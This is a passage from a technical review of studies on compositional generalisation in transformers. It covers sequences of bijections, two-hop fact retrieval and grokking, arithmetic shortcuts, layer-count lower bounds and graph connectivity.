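Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) had already found an extreme case in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*. Their 12-layer models applied five operations in a row to six symbols, each drawn from a set of ten. Each of the five positions had its own four bijections plus the identity, giving 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences of operations. Models that worked step by step could carry out nearly all 3,125 after training on only 100 of them. But moving a single bijection to a position where it had never occurred in training reduced accuracy from 100% to between 11% and 13%, according to the figures in a review copy of the paper, where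 guessing among ten symbols would give 10%. When the training set included 100 sequences with operations out of their usual places, accuracy was 48% even on sequences with all five operations displaced.

Training on each operation in its proper position isn't enough either. Models trained on each bijection alone, with the identity in the other four positions, reached 14% on the 3,125 sequences. Adding ten random sequences to this training set raised the figure to 93%.

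Equivalences can also let step-by-step models reach the right final string despite writing wrong intermediate ones, as Pruthi and colleagues found on the string functions. When the functions were bijections and the identity was excluded, final answers were exactly as accurate as full written solutions. A benchmark that grades only final answers would miss the wrong intermediate strings.

### Larger and pretrained models

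The three-layer models did not fail because they had too few layers. Pruthi and colleagues saw similar results with 12 layers and 12 heads, and Ramesh and colleagues also used 12-layer models. In one of their experiments, each sequence consisted of two bijections, with 25 choices for each. Direct models trained on 500 of the 625 pairs still failed on the other 125.

Pruthi and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a pretrained language model with about a billion parameters, on the string functions. Its accuracy on new sequences depended on shared equivalents in the same way. They ran a more realistic test with Llama 3 8B on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark in which a model has to predict a program's output. It contains several programs by different people for the same problem. They chose nine problems with six programs each and fine-tuned the model on four programs per problem, for none, five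 or all nine of the problems. Accuracy on the remaining programs rose substantially when training included other solutions to the same problem, and only slightly otherwise. Replacing the function names with random strings did not remove the effect, so the model was not just linking names to outputs.

This is the least controlled of the experiments. Two programs for the same problem may use different libraries and share little except their result, and the researchers could not control the length or order of the operations or how well training covered them. Training on other solutions also exposes the model to the problem itself, including its typical inputs and outputs. For a few problems, accuracy improved even without solutions in training. Pruthi and colleagues do not claim that equivalence is the only cause of the gains. They also assume that Llama had not learned to predict program outputs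 before fine-tuning, and they support this by testing the original model. Both models are small by 2026 standards, so the results are a weak guide to how much today's strongest models depend on equivalents.

### Direct models that do produce new functions

Ramesh and colleagues reported limited success for direct models on sequences of five bijections, which seems to conflict with the 0% of Pruthi and colleagues. The accuracy of Ramesh and colleagues is an average over all 3,125 sequences, however, including those used in training. The last column below shows what a model would score if it memorised its training sequences and guessed every symbol of the rest:

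| Training sequences | Share of all sequences | Reported accuracy | Memorising and guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 9% | 13% |
| 500 | 16% | 21% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 32% | 38% | 39% |
| 2,000 | 64% | 66% | 68% |

The reported figures are no better than memorising and guessing would produce, so the two studies agree. Pruthi and colleagues give this explanation and also say that identity padding had introduced equivalences. The second explanation is unnecessary and doesn't seem to fit the setup. Each bijection had a fixed position, so an identity could not change places with it, and two different sequences would have the same effect only by rare coincidence.

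Another experiment by Ramesh and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the claim that direct models need equivalents. It combined one of 25 bijections with one of 25 permutations, which rearrange the six symbols. After training on 250 of the 625 combinations, direct models averaged 99% over all of them, so their accuracy on the 375 new ones was at least 98%. No two of these combinations are equivalent, because a string of six identical symbols is unaffected by rearrangement and so reveals the bijection, and other strings then reveal the permutation. Some permutations differ only by a swap and therefore agree on a tenth of all strings, but such partial matches cannot produce 98% accuracy.

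Ramesh and colleagues suggest that this works because the two operations affect different features of the input. Attention can fetch a symbol from another position, and a feedforward network can replace a symbol using a table, so each operation suits a different part of the network, whatever it is combined with. Two bijections, however, both replace symbols, so a direct model has to store the result of the first in a form that the second can use, although its training data never show that result. The model can avoid this problem and fit the training data just as well by learning one combined table for each pair. Ramesh and colleagues add that a network might need copies of the same bijection in several layers to apply it both early and late. This can't explain the failure on pairs of bijections, because each operation in that experiment always had the same place in the sequence.

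Training settings also matter. With suitable weight decay, Zhang and colleagues' networks and Ali's did well on pairs left out of training. In Zhang and colleagues' study, no training pair had the same overall function as a missing pair, and Ali's operations were bijections. Direct models therefore do not always need shared equivalents. Pruthi and colleagues' models needed them under that study's training conditions, which included weight decay at a single strength.

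### Equivalent parts of an input

The training data often contain enough information to work out what a missing pair of bijections does. Suppose the first operation is P or Q, the second is R or S, and training leaves out only P → R. In training, P → S turns the letter a into k, and Q → S turns m into k. Since S is one-to-one, P must turn a into the same letter that Q turns m into. In training, Q → R turns m into t, so P → R must turn a into t.

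Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) study this kind of inference in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. Their basic task has three input tokens and the answer f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃), where f₁ and f₂ are random tables. Two input fragments, such as two different pairs (x₁, x₂), are k-equivalent if they share at least k contexts in the training data and give the same answer as each other in every context they share. A learner can then replace one fragment with the other. The k-coverage of a training set consists of all the inputs that such replacements can reach from a training example. An earlier version of the paper called this idea the coverage principle.

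Chang and colleagues tested it with eight-layer transformers and a vocabulary of 50 tokens. With 5,000 training examples, every test input made from familiar steps was inside 1-coverage, but a single shared context was not enough in practice. The models learned to answer inputs with more supporting contexts much sooner, and improved late on those with few, even in very long training. Outside coverage, accuracy stayed at the chance level of 1 in 50 however long training lasted. Inside the network, fragments with the same intermediate result f₁(x₁, x₂) had similar vectors, more so when there was more evidence that the fragments were equivalent.

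They also calculated that, for a vocabulary of n tokens, the number of training examples such a learner needs grows roughly as n^(2.5 − 0.5/k), which is n² for k = 1 and n^2.25 for k = 2. The exponents measured in trained transformers were between 2.13 and 2.28 and did not improve as the models grew from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

Replacement works less well when a token affects the answer in two ways. If x₂ is an input to both f₁ and f₂, two fragments with the same intermediate result are interchangeable only if they also have the same x₂. Networks trained on most of the possible combinations still failed to generalise fully within the usual training time. One reached 96% after 36,000 passes through the data, but it had formed a separate version of each intermediate result for each value of x₂. Training the networks to write out the intermediate result reduced the problem but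 did not eliminate it.

Pruthi and colleagues say that Chang and colleagues test new data within one fixed task, whereas their own work tests new tasks, and its equivalence holds between whole sequences of operations. This distinction depends on what we count as data, because the name of an operation is also an input token. We can therefore treat a pair of bijections as Chang and colleagues' task, with the first operation as x₁, the letter as x₂ and the second operation as x₃. The missing pair P → R then has a new overall function but can still lie inside coverage.

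The failures on bijections show that coverage does not guarantee success. In the experiment with 500 of 625 pairs, two interchangeable fragments shared about 16 second operations on average. By a similar rough count, the networks of Chang and colleagues generalised almost perfectly with about four shared contexts. The experiments differ in several ways, including training length, weight decay strength and the number of letters the network must process at once, and any of these could explain the different results.

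### When the visible data determine a missing rule

In the main experiment of *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, a two-layer transformer predicts a row of cells, each 0 or 1, over several time steps. A cell's next value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. These three cells have eight possible combinations of values. Training leaves out the loss wherever one particular combination occurs, so the network never receives the correct answer for it.

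If 101 is missing, comparing it with similar neighbourhoods gives the wrong answer, because its correct value is 0 but 001, 111 and 100, which each differ from it in one digit, all lead to 1. The information about the correct value comes from later steps. The network feeds its predictions back in as the next row, so a wrong value for 101 causes errors in cells that count towards the loss. With one time step, the visible cells contain no information about the missing values, but with two they provide about 31 equations for 12 or 13 unknown cells, and the solution is always unique.

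After 50 passes through the data, 8 of 80 training runs had recovered the missing entry. With 220 passes, 47 of 60 runs did so, on six of the eight neighbourhoods. Accuracy on the missing entry stayed near zero until the network was right on about 85% of the visible cells. Before that, its other mistakes hid the effects of the missing value.

Accuracy also depended on how much data the networks saw in training. For a rule with 32 neighbourhoods, they recovered the missing entries almost perfectly when 14 were hidden, but accuracy fell to 55% when 16 were hidden. For another rule, they reached 97% with 24 hidden.

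The experiment on chains of binary-number operations is closer to the tests with sort, filter and mode. The transformer receives five numbers, a, b, c, d and u. An unknown first operation combines a and b, and an unknown second operation combines the result with c to give d. The transformer has to identify both operations and repeat the calculation with u in place of c. Seven operations give 49 ordered pairs, and the study held out each pair in turn. Accuracy on the held-out pair averaged 41.8% and ranged from 9.2% to 73.2%. Kernel ridge regression, the strongest of the comparison methods that predict from similar examples, averaged 4.3%. On a right shift followed by XOR, the hardest of the four pairs studied in detail, the transformer reached 28.2% and kernel ridge regression 7.2%.

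The study attributes the low scores to a lack of information in the visible chains. Besides the right shift, the problem affects closely related operations such as OR and AND, which often give similar results. But another of the study's comparison methods casts doubt on this explanation. It estimates a table for each operation from the visible chains and then tries every pair. It was right at least 99% of the time on the seven missing pairs reported in detail, which include some of the hardest. The visible data were therefore sufficient for a method with the form of the problem built in, and the transformers did not make full use of them.

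These results do not contradict the 0% that Pruthi and colleagues reported. In the cell experiment, a wrong value for the missing entry indirectly raises the loss, whereas a direct model's answers for a missing pair of bijections do not affect its training loss. In the chains, the missing pair does not affect the loss either, but the network learns to write out the intermediate number, which makes it a step-by-step model. Pruthi and colleagues' step-by-step models also handled new functions. When the network had to name the two operations without writing out the calculation, accuracy on the four pairs studied in detail fell from 28–73% to 6–33%.

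## Combining stored facts in a single pass

Language models also have to combine facts that aren't in the input. The two-hop question "What is the birth year of Barack's wife?" requires two stored facts, that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. Michelle is the bridge entity, which the question doesn't name. A model that first writes out "Michelle" can answer in two easy steps, but a model that answers directly has to find Michelle and then her birth year in a single pass through its layers.

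Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained eight-layer transformers on invented facts. Each of 2,000 entities had 20 random links to other entities, for a total of 40,000 facts. The training data included every fact on its own, such as "Barack, wife" with the answer "Michelle". It also included two-hop questions, such as "Barack, wife, birth year" with the answer "1964", but only 95% of the facts appeared in these. We can call those the connected facts and the other 5% the isolated facts.

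The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, it correctly answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions about connected facts. After about fifty times as much training, it answered nearly all of them correctly, which is an example of grokking. Accuracy on questions that combine two isolated facts was still zero after 2 million steps, although the network had learned each of those facts.

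### Two look-ups in different layers

To find out how the network answered, Wang and colleagues used activation patching and the logit lens, which converts an internal vector into output probabilities as if it came from the last layer. They found that the first five layers look up the first fact. After layer 5, the vector at "wife" represents Michelle, while the vector at "birth year" still represents the relation. The last three layers then combine the two to look up the second fact.

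A single pass goes through the layers once, from bottom to top, so the second look-up must happen in higher layers than the first. The network therefore needs a second copy, in those higher layers, of any fact it uses in the second look-up. Wang and colleagues argue that training rewards storing this copy only for facts that appear second in a training question.

They argue that weight decay favours the method that stores less, as in other cases of grokking. Training includes 7.2 two-hop questions for each of the 38,000 connected facts, or 273,600 questions in all. A network that memorises all the questions and all 40,000 facts stores about 314,000 items. One that uses two look-ups stores the 40,000 facts in its lower layers and at most 38,000 connected facts again in its upper layers, for a total of at most 78,000. Copying the 2,000 isolated facts into the upper layers as well would increase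 the total without improving any training answer.

The tracing supports this account. For questions about isolated facts, the vectors after layer 5 also represented the correct bridge entity and the second relation, so the network had completed the first look-up but failed at the second.

Results from a comparison task weaken the case that the number of layers causes the failure on two-hop questions. A comparison question, such as which of two people is older, also requires two stored facts. The eight-layer network learned to answer these questions even when both facts were isolated. It retrieved the two ages in parallel in its lower layers and compared them in its upper layers, so one copy of each fact was enough. On two-hop questions, larger networks learned faster but showed the same pattern of success and failure.

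Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained models on questions with two, three and four hops. They found that the number of layers needed grows linearly with the number of hops, while the training data needed grows exponentially. But whether a network can answer a question about isolated facts depends on which facts each layer can use, and we can't infer that from the number of layers.

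### An unfamiliar first fact or an unfamiliar second one

Wang and colleagues tested isolated facts only in pairs. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, used the same kind of data and network but also tested questions with one fact of each kind:

| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Connected | Connected | Rises after long training |
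| Isolated | Connected | Rises later still |
| Connected | Isolated | Does not rise |
| Isolated | Isolated | Does not rise |

The same happens with facts that are otherwise familiar. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues removed some connected facts from second place in all the training questions but kept them in first place. The network then failed on test questions that needed these facts second, but did as well as before on the rest. This happened whether or not training also showed every fact on its own. The more often a fact came second in training, the earlier the network learned to use it there.

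The first fact in a two-hop question has an advantage because no position can attend to later ones. The vectors for "Barack, wife" are therefore the same whether or not "birth year" follows, so training on the first fact alone also shapes the vector that the network uses as the bridge in the two-hop question.

That alone isn't enough, because the vector may represent Michelle in a form that the upper layers can't use. Ye and colleagues could read the bridge entity from the layer-5 vector for 92% of connected facts when the network could still answer hardly any new two-hop questions. Later, different facts leading to the same bridge entity came to produce similar vectors. Connected facts did so first, and isolated facts joined them at about the time the network began to answer questions whose first hop was an isolated fact.

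Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested the role of these vectors by replacing the bridge vector in a question with one from another fact that leads to the same entity. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later, the answer stayed correct, first with vectors from connected facts and then with vectors from isolated ones. These two changes coincided with the two rises in accuracy.

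Ye and colleagues call the success with isolated first facts "illusory" because it depends on the overlap between the two kinds of input. It disappeared when they left out the single-fact examples for connected facts. It appeared when 80% of the facts were connected, but not when 50% or 30% were. "Illusory" seems too strong, since the network finds the right bridge entity and uses it for the second look-up, as the intended rule requires. But the success is fragile and doesn't extend to later look-ups: on three-hop questions, the network succeeded with an isolated fact only when that fact came first.

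Zhang, Wang and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence about the second look-up. When the input is "Michelle, birth year", the lower layers find 1964 and the upper layers only have to pass it on. Accordingly, a simple linear map from the layer-5 vector to the final one was nearly exact for single facts, but much less accurate for two-hop questions. The researchers then continued training only the layers from the fifth upwards. They used the isolated facts, presented as internal vectors in place of tokens, and no further two-hop questions. Accuracy rose substantially on both kinds of question that the network had failed. The number of layers was the same as before, so the improvement must come from making the facts usable in the upper layers. (A network can also use one copy for both look-ups if its lower and upper layers share weights, as in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026).)

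### Practising facts in second place

Training on internal vectors takes an extra stage and knowledge of where the network does what. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, looked for a remedy that changes only the training data. They showed every fact a second time, after a placeholder token that carries no information:

| Training example | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Answer |
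|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | Michelle | birth year | | 1964 |
| Two-hop question | Barack | wife | birth year | 1964 |
| Fact after a placeholder | (placeholder) | Michelle | birth year | 1964 |

In the last row, "birth year" is in the same position as in the two-hop question. Michelle's name is in position 2, where a network answering the two-hop question forms its representation of her.

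The main experiment used a model with eight layers and a dataset with 200 entities and 20 relations. Every entity had all 20 relations, so there were 4,000 facts, of which 3,800 were connected and 200 isolated. Training included about 48,000 two-hop questions, or 12.6 per connected fact, which is two-thirds of the two-hop questions that the connected facts allow. None of them used an isolated fact.

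With the ordinary training data, accuracy on pairs of isolated facts stayed near zero. With the placeholder examples added, it rose late in training and eventually reached 100%. Venuto and Venuto then changed one part of the training data at a time:

- Without placeholder examples for the connected facts, the network failed on pairs of isolated facts, even though it had seen all the isolated facts after a placeholder.
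- With placeholder examples for all the connected facts but only some of the isolated ones, accuracy on isolated pairs recovered only in part.
- Without two-hop questions, the network failed on all new pairs, including pairs of connected facts.

The first of these results rules out the simplest explanation, that a fact only has to appear in the right position. This makes sense because Michelle's name is in the input of a placeholder example from the start. The lower layers can look up 1964 as they would for any single fact, so the network doesn't have to make a second copy. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format links the two groups. The connected facts appear both in two-hop questions and after a placeholder, which may lead the network to process everything in the second format in the same way. They measured only accuracy, so we don't know whether the isolated facts ended up in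 the upper layers or the network found another solution.

The partial recovery fits the idea that the network has to be trained on each fact separately in second place. If it had learned a general way of moving facts to where they are used, training on some of the isolated facts in second place should have improved accuracy on the others too. Measuring accuracy for each fact would test this better than the average does.

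The results were weaker at the scale Wang and colleagues used, with 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Accuracy on isolated pairs rose much later and did not reach 100% within the same number of steps. When only some of the isolated facts followed a placeholder, accuracy did not recover. Venuto and Venuto expect that longer training would close the gap, but they lacked the computing resources to test this.

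The remedy brings the training data closer to the test. The test pairs are still new, but the isolated facts now appear in second position during training, which improves module coverage. Ramesh and colleagues' models similarly needed to see operations outside their usual positions. The remedy also requires fairly few examples, because the number of placeholder examples grows with the number of facts, 4,000 in this case, whereas the same facts form 80,000 two-hop questions.

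### Right answers without the bridge

A network can also answer two-hop questions correctly without a second look-up. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained models on single facts but no two-hop questions. They then added an "identity bridge", a set of examples in which the bridge entity is both input and answer, such as "Michelle" with the answer "Michelle". In the simplest version of the task, models trained with these examples answered nearly all two-hop questions correctly.

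Even a model with one layer and equal attention to every token could do this, although it has no way to chain two look-ups. In such a model, each input token gives every possible answer a score, and the scores add up:

score(y | x₁, …, xₛ) = W(x₁, y) + … + W(xₛ, y)

The single fact that Barack's wife is Michelle requires Barack's scores to favour Michelle. Michelle's scores must favour both Michelle, because of the identity example, and 1964, her birth year. Gradient descent tends towards a table W with few independent patterns, so Barack's scores come to resemble Michelle's, and Barack also raises the score of 1964. The relation "birth year" raises the scores of all years above those of all people. These two effects together make the model output 1964 for "Barack, wife, birth year", though it never computes who Barack's wife is.

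Lin, Chen and Xu prove that in the simplest version, with one relation for each hop and many entities, the correct answer gets the highest score if and only if training includes the identity examples. They describe the result as a shortcut that associates the subject directly with the answer, rather than step-by-step reasoning.

The simplest version cannot reveal this shortcut, because each subject has only one possible answer and a direct association is always right. The researchers therefore raised the number of first relations from one to nine, so that a subject such as Barack also has a mother, a teacher and so on, each with a birth year. In the one-layer model, "wife" adds the same scores whoever the subject is, so it cannot identify the right one among Barack's nine answers. Accuracy fell as the number of relations grew. It fell similarly in a standard GPT-2 model and in three newer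 designs with 12 layers, which suggests that these deeper models relied on much the same association. Small initial weights or stronger weight decay reduced the decline. They also brought the vectors for "Barack, wife" closer to those for "Michelle", as a real two-step method would require.

Lin, Chen and Xu found signs of the same association in pretrained language models. After fine-tuning on single facts, the models gave the right answer a higher probability even when the prompt left out the first relation, such as by asking for a novel's birthplace instead of its author's birthplace. This shows that the association exists, but it doesn't show that the models depend on it when the question is complete.

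When Venuto and Venuto tried identity examples on their own data without two-hop questions, accuracy was zero for both connected and isolated facts. Their task has 20 relations that can occur in either hop, so this result is consistent with the decline that Lin, Chen and Xu observed, though the two datasets also differ in other ways. The result also suggests that Venuto and Venuto's placeholder method works differently. That method failed without two-hop questions in training, which a direct association learned from single facts would not need.

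### Sums in fixed and shuffled order

The steps of a calculation raise the same problem, because a network that adds in its lower layers must be able to add again higher up. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model on problems such as

a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, c = ?

with the answer 9. The problems had one to five steps, and all numbers wrapped around at 23. The model had to give the answer directly.

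When the steps always came in the order of the calculation, the model solved every new problem with up to five steps, 99% of those with six and nearly 90% of those with seven. Activation patching showed that it worked step by step, with the result of each step appearing at the end of that step and later layers using it for the next one. When the researchers limited attention to six tokens, the length of one step, no step could use the previous result and the model failed completely.

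This apparent contradiction of the two-hop results may come from a difference in the training data. In the two-hop data, an isolated fact never appears in second place. Here, there are only about 1,600 different steps, counting every pair of numbers in a sum and in a difference either way round. With 25,000 five-step problems in training, each step should appear in fifth place about a dozen times or more.

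The model had also learned a narrower rule than the intended one. When the steps are in a fixed order, the variable in each step always stands for the previous result, so the model could ignore the variable names. Lin, Xie and colleagues then trained a model on problems with the steps in varied order, where the names matter. This model still solved all two-step problems but only 37% to 43% of five-step problems, depending on the order of the steps in the test.

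Its errors reveal the method. In the example above, adding up the numbers with their signs, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4, gives the right answer in any order and without working out a or b. If the second step is b = 3 − a instead, the answer is 22, but adding up the numbers as they stand gives 15. Accuracy on five-step problems depended almost entirely on how many steps subtracted a variable in this way:

| Steps that subtract a variable | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
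|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in order | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |
| Steps shuffled | 90% | 9% | 3% | 2% | 2% |

Guessing would give about 4%. A model that worked step by step should do about equally well in every column, as the model trained on a fixed order did.

Subtracting a variable reverses the sign of everything that went into it, much as a U-turn reverses the car's direction on Liu and colleagues' ring road. An exact parallel method would count the reversals that come after each number. Unlike plain addition, this requires the model to know the order of the steps, which in shuffled problems it can only get from the variable names.

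This is not quite a shortcut as defined earlier, because it doesn't fit the training data. Each step after the first has a one in four chance of subtracting a variable, so about 68% of five-step training problems contain at least one such step. The model performed badly on new problems from the training distribution too.

Lin, Xie and colleagues saw a similar pattern in GPT-4o, a leading language model of 2024. On three-step problems that it had to answer directly, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when two of the steps subtracted a variable.

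Doubling the number of layers from 12 to 24 did not improve accuracy in models trained from scratch, but more data did help. A 24-layer model that started from pretrained weights solved 5% of the hardest five-step problems when the steps were in order. Training on twice as many different problems raised this to 25%, and training on 500,000 different five-step problems raised it to 47%. The researchers conclude that more data doesn't remove the flaw, since accuracy on these problems remained far below the 100% the model reached when no step subtracted a variable.

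## How many layers the task needs

Doubling the number of layers barely helped networks that had to add in shuffled order, and larger networks failed on pairs of isolated facts just as smaller ones did. But some tasks are beyond a transformer with too few layers. "Too few" can mean three things. The network may be unable to express the intended rule with any weights, which can only be shown by a proof. It may be able to express the rule but not learn it. Or it may eventually learn the rule, but would learn it more easily with more layers.

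### Why one layer struggles with a lookup

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a single layer can perform an induction head's lookup only if its size grows in proportion to the length of the input. Size here means the number of heads times the number of entries in each vector times the number of bits in each entry. With two layers, the number of heads and the number of entries per vector can stay fixed, and the number of bits per entry has to grow only with the logarithm of the input length.

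The proof treats the network as a way of sending a message. Alice has k bits, and Bob wants one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. A message that works for every choice must contain at least k bits. Now let Alice's bits fill every second position of a row. Bob fills the other positions with 0s, except for a question mark just before the bit he wants, and the row ends with another question mark:

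0 **1** 0 **0** ? **1** 0 **0** ?

Alice's bits are in bold. The correct output is 1, the bit after the earlier question mark. In a one-layer network, the final position takes a weighted average over the row, and each position's contribution depends only on its token and place. Alice's third bit therefore gets the same attention score whether a question mark or a 0 comes before it. Alice can compute her part of the average without knowing Bob's choice and send it as a few numbers per head. Bob adds his part and computes the answer, so Alice's numbers must be able to hold all k bits. A two-layer network avoids this because its first layer adds information about the previous token to each position.

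This bound is less restrictive for short inputs. A layer with 12 heads, 64 entries per head and 16-bit numbers can pass on roughly 12,000 bits, while a row of 1,000 tokens in Alice and Bob's format holds only 500 of Alice's bits. The theorem doesn't rule out such a layer, although it would have to carry a compressed copy of the whole row to the final position. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each of Alice's positions can hold nearly 16 bits, so by the same argument an input of 100,000 tokens needs about 780,000 bits, which is clearly too many for a layer of ordinary size. Training is also an obstacle. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments in which Bietti and others found it difficult to train one-layer transformers on a version of this task but could train two-layer ones.

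Similar arguments apply to graph search and parity. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) studies networks that search a graph by writing down nodes one at a time and backtracking at dead ends. For a graph with N nodes and many edges, one layer needs a size of order N² just to pick the next node, whereas two layers of size N log N can do the whole search. The saving is in how much information attention has to deliver to one position, not in parameters or running time. For parity, *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (Hsu, 2026) shows that longer value vectors alone don't help a single layer, which needs more heads or more complex processing after attention as the input grows.

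Most proofs that a multi-layer transformer has too few layers for a task depend on unproved conjectures. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes the first proof that doesn't. It establishes that, for any fixed L, an L-layer transformer needs a width that grows polynomially with the input length to apply L functions in sequence. The result covers decoder-only transformers, where each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so it doesn't rule out constructions with bidirectional attention.

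### One, two and three attention layers

Chen and Zou (2024), in *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?*, compared four tasks of increasing difficulty:

| Task | Example | Attention layers that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise a label for each sequence | a stored list | 1 |
| Answer a question from the context | A=1 B=2 A= gives 1 | 2 |
| Recognise a pattern in unfamiliar symbols | ccd and eef belong together, cdd does not | 2 |
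| Match patterns in the context | ccd=1 cdd=2 eef= gives 1 | 3 |

They proved that one layer fails on the second and third tasks, however many heads it has. Consider these four inputs for the second task:

| Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| A=1 B=2 A= | 1 |
| B=1 A=2 B= | 1 |
| B=1 A=2 A= | 2 |
| A=1 B=2 B= | 2 |

In Chen and Zou's one-layer networks, each token adds an amount to each answer's score that depends only on the token and its position. The top two inputs together contain the same tokens in the same positions as the bottom two, so the total score for "1" must be the same in both halves of the table, as must the total for "2". But "1" has to outscore "2" on both inputs in the top half and score lower than "2" on both in the bottom half, which is impossible if the totals are equal.

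The scores add up in this way only because Chen and Zou left out the feedforward networks and used a form of attention whose weights don't have to sum to one. An ordinary transformer layer can combine the tokens' contributions after attention, so a large enough layer might succeed. This is why Sanford and colleagues' theorem gives a minimum size instead of ruling out a single layer altogether.

With two layers, the network can first copy each question to its answer and then search for the matching question. For patterns, the first layer can compare the symbols and turn ccd into "same, same, different", which the second layer maps to a label. The fourth task needs all of these steps, and three layers can do them. In experiments, two-layer networks did no better than guessing on this task, even in training, while three-layer networks solved it and four-layer networks learned it faster. But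 there is no proof that two layers are too few, so a two-layer solution may exist that training failed to find.

### Tripling the reach in a graph

In graph connectivity, a network receives a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges between some of them, and has to decide for every pair of nodes whether a path connects them. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026; first version titled *When Do Transformers Learn Heuristics for Graph Connectivity?*, October 2025) derives the exact limit on what a simplified transformer can express for this task. The simplified transformer has no feedforward networks, and each layer places its output next to the earlier vectors instead of adding it to them.

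At the start, each node has a list of the nodes it can reach in one step, including itself. In the chain a–b–c–d–e, node a has the list {a, b} and node c has {b, c, d}. Attention compares the lists of two nodes, and the score is positive if they overlap. Node a therefore attends to c, because both lists contain b. It then adds c's list to its own, which now includes d, three steps away. It doesn't add e, because none of the nodes it attends to has e on its list. In the next layer, the lists cover three steps. Two lists can overlap if their nodes are up to six steps apart, and adding the second list extends the reach to nine.

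This is the same as taking powers of a matrix. Let A be the matrix with a 1 for every edge and for every node paired with itself, and 0 elsewhere. The entry for nodes i and j in Aᵏ is the number of k-step walks from i to j, where a step may stay in place, so it is positive exactly when j is within k steps of i. Comparing lists gives A², and adding up the lists of the attended nodes multiplies this by A, giving A³. The next layer cubes the result, giving A⁹. The network outputs a path from i to j when their entry in the final matrix is positive.

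The diameter of a graph is the largest distance between any two connected nodes. A network with L layers can handle every graph with a diameter of up to 3ᴸ:

| Layers | Largest diameter at which it can handle every graph | Diameter at which some graph defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 27 | 28 |

The last column assumes that no weight is negative. Ye, Fu and colleagues did not impose this in their experiments, but the trained networks had the same limit. Simplified networks with two layers were right at least 99% of the time on pairs up to 9 steps apart, and those with three layers on pairs up to 27 steps apart. Both were unreliable beyond those distances. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9 steps.

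In graph search, the number of steps a network can look ahead also grows exponentially with its number of layers. Ma and Sojoudi show by construction that a network with k ≥ 3 layers can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead before choosing a branch, which is 2, 3, 5 and 9 steps for three to six layers. A better construction might allow more steps.

### Counting edges instead of following paths

Ye, Fu and colleagues also trained standard two-layer transformers on random 20-node graphs, where each possible edge had an 8% chance of appearing. The networks got nearly every new graph of this kind completely right. They got almost none right when the graph consisted of two separate ten-node chains or two separate ten-node cliques (groups in which every node has an edge to every other).

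A lack of layers can't explain this. The chains have a diameter of 9, which two layers can handle, and the cliques have a diameter of 1. Adding layers didn't help either. The networks had learned to rely at least partly on a shortcut, each node's degree (the number of edges it has).

In the training graphs, a node has 1.5 edges on average, and about a fifth of the nodes have none. Nodes with several edges usually belong to the same large connected group, so two such nodes probably have a path between them. In the two cliques, every node has nine edges, so this rule wrongly predicts paths between the cliques. In the two chains, nearly all nodes have two edges, so the number of edges doesn't indicate which chain a node is in.

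The shortcut arises from the symmetry of the task. The numbering of the nodes is arbitrary, so a network that treats all nodes alike can compare two lists in only two ways. The first matches each entry with the entry for the same node, which detects overlaps and leads to matrix powers. The second matches every entry in one list with every entry in the other, which gives the product of the lists' lengths and so depends only on degrees. Ye, Fu and colleagues proved that such a network's weights split into these two parts, and found that trained networks came close to this form.

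Both parts grow at first, because both raise the scores of connected pairs. In one experiment, this phase took about 200 of 10,000 training steps. After that, the outcome depends on the data. Gradient descent reduces the degree part when the following quantity is positive and increases it when the quantity is negative:

E[ Σ(no path) Dᵢⱼ − Σ(path) ((1 − φᵢⱼ)/φᵢⱼ) · Dᵢⱼ ]

E is the average over training graphs, Dᵢⱼ measures how much the degree part raises the score of the pair (i, j), and φᵢⱼ is the network's estimate of the probability that a path exists. The first sum is the penalty for false paths between separate groups, and the second is the benefit of raising scores that are too low.

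If matrix powers give a connected pair an estimate of 0.99, the factor (1 − φ)/φ is about 0.01, and the pair contributes almost nothing to the second sum. Training on graphs within the network's limit therefore reduces the degree part, because that part mainly creates false paths. But if two connected nodes are further apart than the network can reach, matrix powers can't raise their score. If their estimate is 0.01, the factor is 99, and only the degree part can reduce the loss. Training on graphs that are too hard for the network therefore teaches it to use the shortcut, even on graphs it could have handled correctly.

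### Removing the graphs that are too hard

The theory suggests removing these graphs from the training data. When Ye, Fu and colleagues trained a one-layer simplified network only on graphs of diameter up to 3, the part that computes matrix powers grew to make up nearly all of the weights. They then repeated the original experiment with standard two-layer transformers, training only on graphs of diameter up to 9. These networks generalised to the two chains, while those trained on all random graphs did not.

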